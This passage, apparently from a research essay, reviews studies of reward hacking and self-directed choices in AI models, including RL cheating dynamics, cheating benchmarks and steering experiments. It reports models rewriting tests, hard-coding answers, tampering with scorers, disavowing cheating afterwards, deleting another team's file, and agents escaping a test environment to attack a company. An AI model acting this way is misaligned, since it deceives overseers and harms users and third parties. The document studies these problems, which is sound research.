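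Models inflated their grades much less, by about 0.20, when they had to judge whether a film review was positive. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work has a lower expected reward on an ambiguous task, which makes the certain reward from a high self-grade more attractive. Grades may also creep upwards more easily on such tasks. An answer to a sum is either right or wrong, but it is hard to say whether a summary deserves 0.6 or 0.7, and a later grade of 0.8 would be just as hard to dispute.

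One of the two models, Mistral-7B, kept doing the task while inflating its grades, and got about 75 per cent of single-digit sums right. A developer who checked only whether its work was acceptable might not have noticed the cheating. Both models were small and could tamper only by writing down a higher number, so the results can't show how a stronger model would use more complicated kinds of access.

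### Does a general taste for reward grow?

A model that cheats in many situations may have learned many separate habits, or it may have learned to look for whatever earns reward. In the second case, it could exploit a new loophole the first time it encountered one.

Højmark and colleagues designed their study of OpenAI's o3 to distinguish reward-seeking from old habits. They took versions of the model from successive stages of a single RL run and taught each version that its grader favored one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Old habits can't easily explain which one a version chose, because the beliefs were new. Later versions increasingly chose what the grader favored, which is better evidence of reward-seeking than a rising rate of cheating would be. However, the evidence comes from one run of one model, and these versions hadn't gone through the safety training that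 products receive.

Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) predict in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is close to the hypothesis in *Physics of RL*. If a model trains in 20 environments in turn, a trick that works in only one can be reinforced only a twentieth of the time, but the strategy of working out what the grader wants can be reinforced every time. The trick may still win out if the model uses it far more often at the start. Developers often vary training so that models don't learn narrow tricks, but on this account the variety may lead them to learn reward seeking instead.

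Some evidence suggests a simpler tendency inside small models. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters the ability to rewrite the tests for their code. They wrote pairs of everyday sentences that differed in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut, and used them to find a pattern in each model's internal numbers that matched this difference. During training, the pattern grew stronger as cheating rose, and it separated attempts that cheated from the rest very well. Similar patterns for deception and for awareness of being tested followed the cheating less closely. Wu and Tang conclude that these models represent cheating mainly as taking an opportunity, and less as deceiving anyone. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model can cheat a lot without anything resembling a plan against its overseers.

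### Convenient justifications

A model that writes out its reasoning often justifies taking a shortcut. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) argues that training can favour convenient justifications. Suppose a model notices a shortcut in 20 rollouts. In ten, it reasons that the test is probably out of date, so working around it is fine, and it gets full marks each time. In the other ten, it reasons that working around the test would be cheating, does the task honestly and succeeds three times. Training then strengthens the first line of reasoning much more than the second, whether or not the test was out of date.

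This matters for slides because it can loosen the standard each step has to pass. An honest model might apply its standard correctly and refuse a shortcut. But if training rewards whichever reading of the standard allows the shortcut, the model can keep the rule "don't cheat" and come to think that very little counts as cheating. The woman with the wristband does something similar when she decides that pacing the kitchen also counts as exercise.

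METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models with this gap between rule and conduct. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, saw several models earn impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code or undermining the set-up of a task. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed they knew that users didn't want this behaviour. Judging by those answers, they would have refused to behave this way if someone had described the behaviour to them in advance. However, a model can easily disavow cheating, and its disavowal can't show whether it had persuaded itself that this case was different or had never consulted the rule.

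### Why steady growth looks like a jump

Cheating often seems to appear suddenly during training. This can happen even when the pressure toward cheating stays constant, because cheating's share of the model's behavior grows slowly while it is rare and faster as it becomes more common.

The odds of cheating are the share of rollouts that cheat divided by the share that don't. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, so they are zero when half of rollouts cheat and negative when fewer do. Suppose 0.1 per cent of rollouts cheat at first and the log-odds rise by 0.05 at every training step. After t steps, the share is

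p(t) = 1/(1 + e^(6.907 − 0.05t)).

| Training step | Share of rollouts that cheat | Cheats expected in a sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 46 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 92 | 9% | 1.8 |
| 138 | 50% | 10 |
| 184 | 91% | 18 |
| 230 | 99% | 19.8 |

Someone who read 20 rollouts at each of these points would probably see no cheats at the first two, a couple at the third, and ten at the fourth. She might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that something had happened around step 100, although the push toward cheating was the same at step 1.

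The steady rise follows from a simple version of the rule that the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, in which a behaviour gains in proportion to how common it is and how far it beats the average reward. Let p be the share of rollouts that cheat, c the average reward for cheating and r the average reward for honest work. The average over all rollouts is pc + (1 − p)r, so cheating beats it by (1 − p)(c − r). If k sets the speed of learning, the share grows at each step by

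Δp = k × p(1 − p)(c − r),

which raises the log-odds by about k(c − r). With k = 0.1, a cheat that always works and honest work that succeeds half the time, this is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05.

The push towards cheating therefore depends on how often honest attempts fail. If the model solved 90 per cent of problems honestly, cheating would need about 690 steps to reach half of all rollouts. If it solved 10 per cent, 77 steps would be enough. The same calculation gives a rough size for the effect that van der Weij and colleagues predict. In training on 20 environments, a strategy rewarded in all of them would take 138 steps, but a trick rewarded just as much in only one would take about 2,760.

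### What happens in real training runs

Attempts to cheat in Wu and Tang's training runs were common at first, then fell, then rose again. Their two models worked on medium and hard programming problems and earned 0.5 points if their code compiled and 3 more if it passed all the tests. For roughly the first ten steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests in many rollouts, but their own code couldn't pass the new tests. From then until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems instead. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any code would pass, and cheating became the dominant strategy. Both models went through the same three phases in five repeated runs each.

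The formula above fits this pattern if the reward for cheating changes. The log-odds of cheating fall while cheating fails, because c is lower than r, and rise once it works. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models more about what would pass, which made them better at cheating. It is also possible that a common kind of cheating that failed competed from the start with a very rare kind that worked. Total cheating would then fall while the dangerous kind grew. Either way, a developer who saw cheating decline between steps 10 and 25 would have been wrong to conclude that the problem was going away.

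Wu and Tang also tested whether the return to cheating depended on how rarely honest work was rewarded. When given easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating, but the other, which solved fewer, did. They then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, trying limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner cheating returned, as the formula predicts when r falls. Similarly, Lenoir and colleagues' rats mostly left cocaine alone when they had sweet water.

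The formula is a worse fit for the model that never went back. A cheat that earns more reward than honest work should eventually spread. But training can only reinforce what a model tries, so a great deal depends on luck early on. If a cheat appears in one rollout in 1,000, a batch of 16 attempts at a problem has a 1.6 per cent chance of including it, and a batch of 64 has about a 6 per cent chance.

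Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, measured how much. They collected 325 training runs, with more than 19 million rollouts in total, on programming problems with planted loopholes. The runs followed 33 recipes, which differed in factors such as model size, problem order and the number of attempts per problem. They defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts contain cheating, which is step 138 in the table above.

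The initial rate of cheating didn't determine when the onset came. Some models that cheated more before RL took longer to reach it, and runs of the same recipe also differed. This makes sense if RL increases cheating faster in some runs than in others. A model that starts out cheating 1 per cent of the time and gains 0.02 in log-odds at each step needs 230 steps to cheat half the time. One that starts at 0.1 per cent and gains 0.05 needs only 138, even though it would look ten times safer in a test before training.

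SimHack itself is a simulator that predicts the onset without training the model in question. For each problem, it stores the chances of a correct solution, a cheat and anything else. It draws imaginary rollouts from these chances, shifts the log-odds according to which rollouts earned more than average, and repeats. Leaving out a smoothing term, the shift Δ since the start of training changes at each step to

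(1 + ηA)Δ + ηb,

where η is the learning rate, and A and b depend on the rollouts just drawn. If A is zero and ηb is 0.05, this is the steady rise in the table. If ηA is 0.01 instead, each gain makes later gains larger, and cheating reaches 50 per cent at step 87 and 99 per cent at step 120. The jump then looks even more sudden.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when cheating would jump in a model with 4 billion parameters under eight new training recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent, or about 16 steps for a jump that began at step 138. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5 per cent, because the runs varied so much. So the timing of a jump can be fairly predictable even when it surprises anyone watching the cheating rate.

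The best training recipes that Deng and colleagues found with the simulator delayed the onset of cheating by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four ordinary recipes, and had slightly higher honest accuracy. Giving a model easy problems first, a common practice, tended to make cheating start earlier. They suggest that this leaves the hard problems for the end, when few honest successes compete with a cheat. More attempts per problem also made cheating start earlier, presumably because the model found the cheat sooner.

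The data also show a small escalation in severity. In one environment, a model could see a few of the tests and earn full reward by passing only those. At first, most rollouts that did so were bad solutions that happened to pass. Blatant cheats, with the expected answers written into the code, were much rarer, but they came to dominate. Both earned the same reward, so the reward gave the model no incentive to choose the milder one. Blatant cheats probably also pass more reliably than bad solutions.

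All of these runs used small models, known loopholes and cheats that a detector could recognise. Leading developers work in more complicated settings. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 statement by Anthropic that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. Developers can also penalise the cheats they detect, but this may teach a model to hide them. Penalising the model's written reasoning carries the same risk.

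### How much do current models cheat?

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat than their older ones. Developers have trained the newest models the most, so these models should be the worst if training always turned small cheats into large ones. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, which also sells private tests to AI developers.

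Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

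| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The decline in cheating from a company's older models to its newer ones is more informative than the ranking between companies. The rate fell from 14.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5, and Google's newer models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures are uncertain, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the models are unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

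Rates from different tests can't be compared directly. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them cheated. Most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8 per cent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to skip work, 13 models had rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent.

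*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found far more cheating on another set of cybersecurity tasks. Across 22 models, 37.1 per cent of apparent successes involved cheating, whereas an earlier government audit of a similar kind of test had found it in only 0.3 per cent of logs. Some of the gap is due to closer checking, since Kouremetis's study audited every attempt individually. Telling the models not to cheat, in increasingly strict terms, cut the rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent of attempts. However, a larger share of the remaining cheating involved probing the test's own infrastructure rather than looking up answers online, so the overall rate can fall while the cheating that remains gets worse. Agents are also influenced by their surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that they copy cheats from their teammates.

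Gray Swan's results are good evidence that developers can greatly reduce the kinds of cheating they know how to look for, but they don't show whether the preference for reward that Højmark and colleagues measured has weakened too. The model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study also did well on the tests most like its safety training and badly on others. The tracker doesn't test the claim in Cawley's headline that cheating at low stakes points to larger problems at high stakes. The support for that claim comes from the training experiments.

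A low rate also doesn't show how serious the rare cases are. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Like a coding model that writes in the answers to ten tests, these agents were trying to get a score without doing the task, but they were also able to break into another company's systems to get it.

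## What do AI models do when they can choose their own comfort?

As AI models carry out longer tasks by themselves, some of their choices affect their own situation. A model may be able to end an abusive conversation or hand a tedious job to another model. Many of these are comfort choices, since there are sensible reasons to end an abusive conversation whatever it is like for the model. They could still lead gradually to reward capture if each one made the next more likely. Because the model's weights are fixed during a task, earlier choices could affect later ones only through the conversation, where the model can read what it did before.

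### A losing slot machine

Gambling is a useful test of whether repeated choice causes trouble by itself, because it requires no assumptions about what a model finds pleasant. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine that pays three times the stake 30 per cent of the time. A player loses an average of 10 cents per dollar staked, so the best choice is to stop at once. In some games every bet was $10, and in others the model could bet anything from $5 to $100. The models went bankrupt in 0 to 3 per cent of games with fixed bets and in 5 to 72 per cent of games where they chose the amount.

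That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being free to choose, because $10 bets are also small. A player betting $10 has to lose at least ten times to go broke, and every model stopped after fewer than ten rounds on average. So Lee and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, which had gone bankrupt most often, one freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The stake is always $70 | 2% |
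| The model picks a stake of up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a stake of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| The model picks a stake of up to its whole balance every round | 80% |

Under all four rules, the model could decide after each round whether to go on, so that choice alone didn't make it go broke. It usually stopped at its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. A player who bet $10 in each of 16 rounds would go broke only about 12 per cent of the time, so the model must often have bet much more than $10.

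A fixed stake of $70 also makes the danger obvious, because the first loss takes most of the money. A player who can bet less can lose the same amount gradually. When GPT-4o-mini had to bet exactly $30, $50 or $70 a round, it went bankrupt in at most 5 per cent of games. When it could bet any amount up to those limits, it went bankrupt in 15 to 18 per cent. Even with a limit of $70, it bet only $15 to $20 on average, but these smaller bets led to more bankruptcies because it played for 17 to 20 rounds.

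Lee and colleagues caution that in many of the fixed-stake games, the model never placed a bet. When they repeated the comparison, Llama bet in only 56 of 100 fixed-stake games and went bankrupt in 6 of those 56. When it could change its stake, it went bankrupt in 82 of 100 games. Counting only games with at least one bet, the bankruptcy rate was 11 per cent with a fixed stake and at least 82 per cent with a changeable one, so most of the difference remains. Gemma-2-9B, another small model, went bankrupt in 1 of the 21 fixed-stake games in which it bet and in 15 of 100 games with a changeable stake, which is too little data to say much.

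There is also some evidence that the bets grew. Across all six models, the share of the balance that a model bet rose by an average of 58 per cent after a loss. With fixed bets it rose by 10 per cent, because $10 is a larger share of $90 than of $100. The 58 per cent is probably too high, since Lee and colleagues counted any cut in the share as zero, so even a model that varied its bets at random would seem to raise them. But in Llama's games the share also tended to climb from round to round, much more than with fixed bets.

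In a second game, Lee and colleagues let the models choose between three losing gambles and a safe exit, and told some of them to first set a target, an amount at which they would stop. Bankruptcies rose from about 19 to 36 per cent with a target, even though a fixed stopping point might have helped. In nearly half of the games, the model raised its target as it played. Like Gandhi with his pills, the models could move their own limit, and nothing external prevented them from doing so.

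Of all the experiments in which models make choices about their own situation or money, this one comes closest to showing a slide. The model goes broke through a series of bets, many of them modest, and the target at which it should stop changes along the way. Lee and colleagues didn't ask the models beforehand whether they would accept losing everything, so the evidence that they would have refused is indirect. The slide also doesn't end in reward capture, because the model loses the money it was playing for. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe the behaviour, and they don't claim that a model feels craving.

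### Images made to be chosen

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, offered models something closer to a treat than slot machine money, which a model can't spend. They started with an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step so that a particular model preferred it more and more strongly to other things. The finished images, which they call "euphorics", look like coloured static to people, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a baby. The images also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness, although the researchers had made the images using only the models' choices.

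The researchers then gave a model four options that looked the same and had it pick one in each of 100 rounds. One option led to euphoric images. The other three led to good ordinary images, poor ordinary images and images made to be disliked. The model had to try each option once in the first four rounds and could then pick freely. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, a summary of the study, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B picked the euphoric option 61 per cent of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78 per cent and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82 per cent. Random picks would give 25 per cent. Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, also reports that models came to choose this option most of the time, but gives no figures.

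The Center for AI Safety calls this "addiction-like behavior". The totals show a preference, but not whether it grew. A model that picked at random for ten rounds and then chose the euphoric option 88 per cent of the time would have the same total, 82 per cent, as one whose rate climbed steadily from 64 to 100 per cent. The first would have found an option it preferred and kept choosing it, while the second might be escalating. Even a steady climb could mean that the model was still learning what each option led to. Ahmed and Koob's rats, by contrast, already knew what the lever did when their cocaine use escalated.

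The models also gave up nothing by making this choice, since all the other options were worse pictures. Lenoir and colleagues' rats would have looked devoted to cocaine if nobody had offered them sweet water. A better measure of a model's preference for the images is what it will give up for them. In another test, the researchers promised models a euphoric image while the models were handling unsafe requests. According to the summary, the models complied more often than when the researchers threatened them with an unpleasant image, but most of the differences were below 5 percentage points. The effect matters for safety, but it is small for something described as a drug.

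Models also acted on their preferences in a setting closer to ordinary use. When they had a tool for ending the conversation, they used it more often in conversations they rated badly, and larger models did so more. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its lowest ratings to attempts to make it break its rules, below conversations with a user in crisis, and rated writing low-quality search-engine text about as badly as helping with fraud. Ending a manipulative conversation is sensible, but some legitimate work also got low ratings, and a model that could drop whatever it rated badly might drift towards the tasks it rated well. The study did not test this by letting a model choose its work for weeks.

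### Models that can dose themselves

Researchers normally decide when to apply activation steering. In *Machinic Psychopharmacology*, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute let the models decide. They made 40 steering patterns, with names such as "focused", "calm", "melancholic" and "caffeine", and gave them to two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, as tools to use on themselves. They did most of the work in two or three days at a hackathon, so the results are preliminary.

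In about 1,000 attempts at ordinary maths problems, neither model used a pattern when use was optional, so the true rate of optional use was probably below 0.3 per cent. This was also a sensible choice, because when Black and Bloom required the models to use a pattern, the smaller model's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points and the larger one gained little or nothing.

The models behaved differently when a simulated user rejected every answer, right or wrong, for five rounds. Qwen3-8B dosed itself in up to 68 per cent of attempts, while Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 10 per cent. Qwen3-8B mostly took "focused" and "creative", but it also often took "dumbed_down", which it almost never chose when it could explore freely. Black and Bloom suggest that "dumbed_down" may work as a kind of off-switch under pressure.

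The results for different user tones count against the idea that distress caused the dosing. Qwen3-8B used the tools in roughly 10 per cent of attempts when the user was neutral or aggressive, and in nearly 70 per cent when the user was sarcastic. If the model were dosing itself to cope with bad treatment, aggression should have increased its tool use too. Some doses also had a practical purpose. In one conversation, the model took "honest" and then told the user a little more bluntly that the problem had no solution.

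These results show that circumstances affect whether a model uses the tools. They don't show whether a model needed more each time, because Black and Bloom counted only whether it used a tool at least once in an attempt. The best hint of such escalation comes from early versions of the free-exploration test. Models often took such large doses that they could no longer call the tool that cleared the effects, and got stuck in repetitive loops. Black and Bloom added a monitor, which they called a "trip sitter", to clear the steering when a model's writing became incoherent.

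A model can get stuck this way without wanting the dose any more than it did at first. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that it adds a dose on 20 per cent of turns. With one dose active, it clears the effects on 30 per cent of turns. With two it is more muddled and clears them on 10 per cent, and with three it can't use the tool at all. This model would get stuck after about 31 turns on average. Each dose looks reversible when the model takes it, and the first two are, but each further dose makes the model less able to clear the effects.

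Qwen3-8B also took repeat doses of some patterns, including "melancholic". Redosing can mean that a model likes an effect, or that the first dose was too weak to do much. A simpler explanation may be that a pattern that makes gloomy words more likely also makes the model more likely to call a tool with a gloomy name, so one dose could lead to another without any preference for the state it produces. This fits Qwen3-8B's results, where the share of negative choices was about three times as large when the tools worked as when they secretly did nothing. But the larger model's choices were about equally negative either way.

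### Escaping a bad state

A cleaner test would hide what the tool does, so that the tool's name can't influence the choice. Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran such a test on OLMo-2-32B in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They steered the model with a pattern taken from passages about good and bad feelings, but told it only that they were making an "adjustment". After two turns under the adjustment, the model received one tool that applied it and another that cleared it, and had eight turns to use them. From the second turn on, the researchers kept switching the adjustment back on by default.

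| Adjustment | Share of turns on which the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Strong negative | about 35% |
| Half-strength negative | about 21% |
| Positive | 4–5% |
| Random pattern | about 7% |

The model was five times as likely to clear a strong negative state as to clear a random disturbance. But it left the negative state in place on about two-thirds of turns, which casts doubt on the idea that it wanted to escape. In one conversation, it cleared the steering in the same turn that it wrote that it had no personal experiences.

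The model made little effort to get the positive state. On the first turn with the tools, before any default steering, it applied a strong positive adjustment in 27 of 200 conversations. It applied a random adjustment in 13, and when it had experienced no steering at all, it tried the tool in 20. The difference between 27 and 20 could easily be chance. Berg and Kaiser would have needed about 1,300 conversations in each group to reliably detect a difference that small, so they can't rule out a small preference, and the slide into reward capture starts with small preferences. But the model's use of the tool stayed low in later turns too, so there was no sign of a growing preference for the positive state.

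A model that only escapes bad states would have no reason to continue once it reached a neutral state, while a model that pursued ever better states would have no such stopping point. The first model would escalate only if relief made its next state worse, as cocaine does in Koob's theory. However, the evidence for escape rather than pursuit comes from a single model.

Berg and Kaiser's main experiment, on seven open models, also bears on whose state a model is acting on. Each model read or wrote passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". The researchers steered the model while it processed the passages about one place, then turned the steering off and asked where it would like to continue. In one version, the text was identical whether they steered positively, negatively or not at all, so only the numbers the model had stored while reading differed. Even so, five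 of the seven models clearly favoured a place more when the steering had been more positive.

This rules out the explanation that the models were just responding to cheerful or gloomy words. But Berg and Kaiser also changed the passages so that a woman called Maya visited the places instead of the model. In all three models they tested, steering Maya's visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering its own visits. It also shifted predictions about where a third person would go, though he had never been to either place. The models seem to have stored something like "that is a nice place" rather than "I felt good there". A single choice between two places also can't show a gradual slide into reward capture.

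### A pain button that wasn't about relief

In September 2026, *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) seemed to show that models will act to relieve their own pain even when this harms someone else. The researchers identified a pattern associated with pain in 25 open models, then steered three Qwen 2.5 models with it and offered each a choice of two buttons. One would, for example, relieve the model's pain but delete the photos of the user's children, and the other did nothing. The two larger models almost never pressed the harmful button without steering, but pressed it in 55 and 71 per cent of trials when steered.

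The first version of the study presented this as an attempt to relieve pain. The researchers ran more controls and dropped that interpretation by the third version, in October. The table shows why, using results from the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Choice offered | No steering | Random pattern | Pain pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve pain and delete the photos, or do nothing | 0–4% | 15% | 55% |
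| Delete the photos with no relief, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 88% |
| Relieve pain at no cost, or do nothing | 86% | 81% | 56% |

Each figure is the share of trials in which the model picked the first option. The model pressed the button less when it offered relief, the opposite of what we would expect from a model seeking relief. It was also less likely to accept free relief when steered with pain than when not steered. When the researchers asked which of two buttons was better and which was worse, it often named the harmful one both times. The steering seems to have disrupted the model's usual avoidance of harm without giving it a goal of its own.

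After pressing the button, models pressed it again much more often if it had secretly failed to remove the pain pattern. They did almost the same when the pattern was random, so they were responding to whether any steering was on, not trying to relieve pain. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a follow-up with the smallest of the three models, found that when the model named pain as its state, it mostly took this from the text of the conversation. Restoring the pain pattern made such reports rarer.

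Ordinary mistreatment didn't have the same effect as steering. Tagliabue and colleagues took 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model, and offered it the photo-deleting button without steering it. The model never pressed the button in 560 trials. The study therefore shows that artificially changing a model's internal numbers can make it choose very badly, but it provides no evidence that models seek comfort, let alone increasing amounts of it. The self-dosing under frustration that Black and Bloom found needs the same kind of controls, such as checking whether a model stops once a dose has worked.

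### Preference, character or imitation?

Researchers disagree about what these choices mean. Some think models have real preferences about their own states, at least in the sense that they reliably act to get some and avoid others. Others think the model is playing the character of a helpful assistant and doing what that character would do if someone mocked its work. The model may also be imitating the many stories in its training data about gamblers, drug users and people in pain.

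Imitation clearly explains some of the behaviour. Models often acted intoxicated, in a very human way, even when Black and Bloom's tools secretly did nothing. Imitation explains other results less well. When Lee and colleagues showed models an example game in which the player kept raising the bets, bankruptcies rose in only one of six comparisons. The models could still be imitating gambling stories from their original training, but this result suggests that they don't simply copy whatever player they see. In Berg and Kaiser's fixed-text experiment, the words contained nothing to imitate.

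Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from different stages of its training. The hidden steering hardly affected the choices of the version trained only to predict text, even though that version had already been trained on most of the human stories. The effect appeared mainly when the developers trained the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. This is evidence against pure imitation, but it doesn't show whether the model has a real preference or is playing a character, because the same training helps turn a text predictor into an assistant.

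In Gioino's article, the philosopher Jeff Sebo says it is unclear whether a model's apparent feelings are its own or those it attributes to the character of a helpful assistant. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) argues in more detail that current experiments can't tell. He accepts that researchers have found internal states that affect what models do, but argues that their tests don't distinguish states that are good or bad for a model from preferences, judgements of value, feelings the model attributes to someone, and role-play.

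Ren and colleagues' method of measuring well-being illustrates the difficulty. They pasted two conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". A model could answer by judging which conversation had gone better, or which an assistant would enjoy more, without being in any particular state. They also had the model rate each conversation by itself. Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47, so one accounts for only about 22 per cent of the variation in the other. The measures agreed more closely in more capable models, but those models might also be better at playing a consistent character.

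Testing models' choices as well as their words helps only up to a point. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found that what models said they preferred often matched what they did, but the match was closer in some models than others, and the answers changed when the researchers varied the questions. They were uncertain whether they had measured the models' welfare at all.

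Whether a model is playing a character or acting on a preference matters less for the risk of a slide. A model that bets and loses its whole balance while playing a reckless gambler has still lost the money. But the two explanations imply different remedies. A developer could change a character's habits by changing the instructions or the character, while a preference should persist across different instructions and attempts to talk the model out of it. Lee and colleagues' results are closer to the first case, since an explicit instruction to maximise expected value reduced the harm from letting models choose their bets.

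Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. The best-known models in the gambling study are GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The steering experiments used open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, because steering a model requires access to its internal numbers. Ren and colleagues measured preferences in leading models from early 2026, but their four-option test used open models. Newer models might be better at keeping to a limit. But they also work alone for longer, which gives small choices more time to add up.

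*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should track these states whether or not models feel anything, because the states affect how models behave. Its clearest example is an Anthropic experiment in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation raised its rate of reward hacking from 5 to 70 per cent. Jhaveri and colleagues accept that naturally arising states are weaker than steered ones, so they tested frustration without steering. They gave Gemma 3 27B a series of tasks and rejected its answers. Several measures of frustration rose, and the model became more likely to break the rules. For example, it looked at the answer key 38 percentage points more often. Further training on the model's own worked solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking.

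These results are preliminary and come from one model, but they suggest how a passing state could have lasting effects. None of the experiments trained a model on the choices it made when frustrated, though ordinary RL does something similar whenever a task is hard and most attempts fail. Suppose frustration raised a model's rate of cheating from 2 to 40 per cent, and the cheating earned reward. If each training step added 0.05 to the log-odds of cheating, as in the earlier example, the model would take 78 steps to cheat half the time if it started calm, but only 8 if it started frustrated. It might then go on cheating after the frustration had passed.

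## Can the people in charge slide as well?

People decide what to train a model on, how to test it and when to release it, so a supervisor may be able to stop a slide that the model and its users can't see. This works only if her standard stays fixed. If she uses a rolling baseline, she can approve the whole slide one step at a time.

### Pennies in a jar

A well-known experiment that seemed to show this happening has not held up. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed participants pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. Participants earned 4 per cent of each estimate they approved, but to approve one they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the true amount. The computer checked one estimate in ten at random and deducted $5 if the participant had approved one that was too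 far off.

For half of the 76 participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. Everyone then judged six estimates of about $14. The gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent. In a second experiment, the approval rates were 43 and 12 per cent. Those participants then guessed the contents of four more jars themselves and were paid for accuracy. The gradual group's guesses averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, so the slow rise may have slightly raised what people believed the jars held, though not close to $14.

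Even taken at face value, the approval rates don't show that people failed to notice the change. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in penalties, so someone who knew it was false still gained 6 cents on average by signing. Gino and Bazerman ran two further experiments and concluded that people had partly failed to notice. A slowly moving standard also doesn't explain why the gradual group's approval rate jumped between rounds 11 and 12, from 26 to 61 per cent in the first experiment and from 27 to 59 per cent in the second, when the estimates had hardly changed.

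The larger problem is that a direct replication of one of the penny-jar paper's studies did not confirm the original result. Max Bazerman, who took part in the replication, reported this in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website about the data behind Francesca Gino's joint papers. He wrote that he no longer stands by the paper's claims, that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and that he never had the raw data. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). The Atlantic reports that an internal investigation had found misconduct in four papers, which Gino denies. Particle.news' *Harvard Revokes Francesca Gino's Tenure Over Data Manipulation Allegations* dates the studies in question to between 2012 and 2020, which would exclude the penny-jar paper. The failed replication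 is reason enough to give that paper little weight.

Another experiment, which Big Think describes, looked at people's own cheating. In the last round, each problem paid $2.50. About 60 per cent of people who had already had chances to cheat for smaller sums cheated in that round, compared with about 30 per cent of those who had no earlier chance. This suggests that early steps make later ones more likely, but the first group had also had two rounds to learn that cheating went unpunished. Their estimate of the risk may have changed rather than their standards.

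### The seals on the space shuttle

Better evidence of a moving standard comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. It broke apart because a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between the rocket's segments against hot gas.

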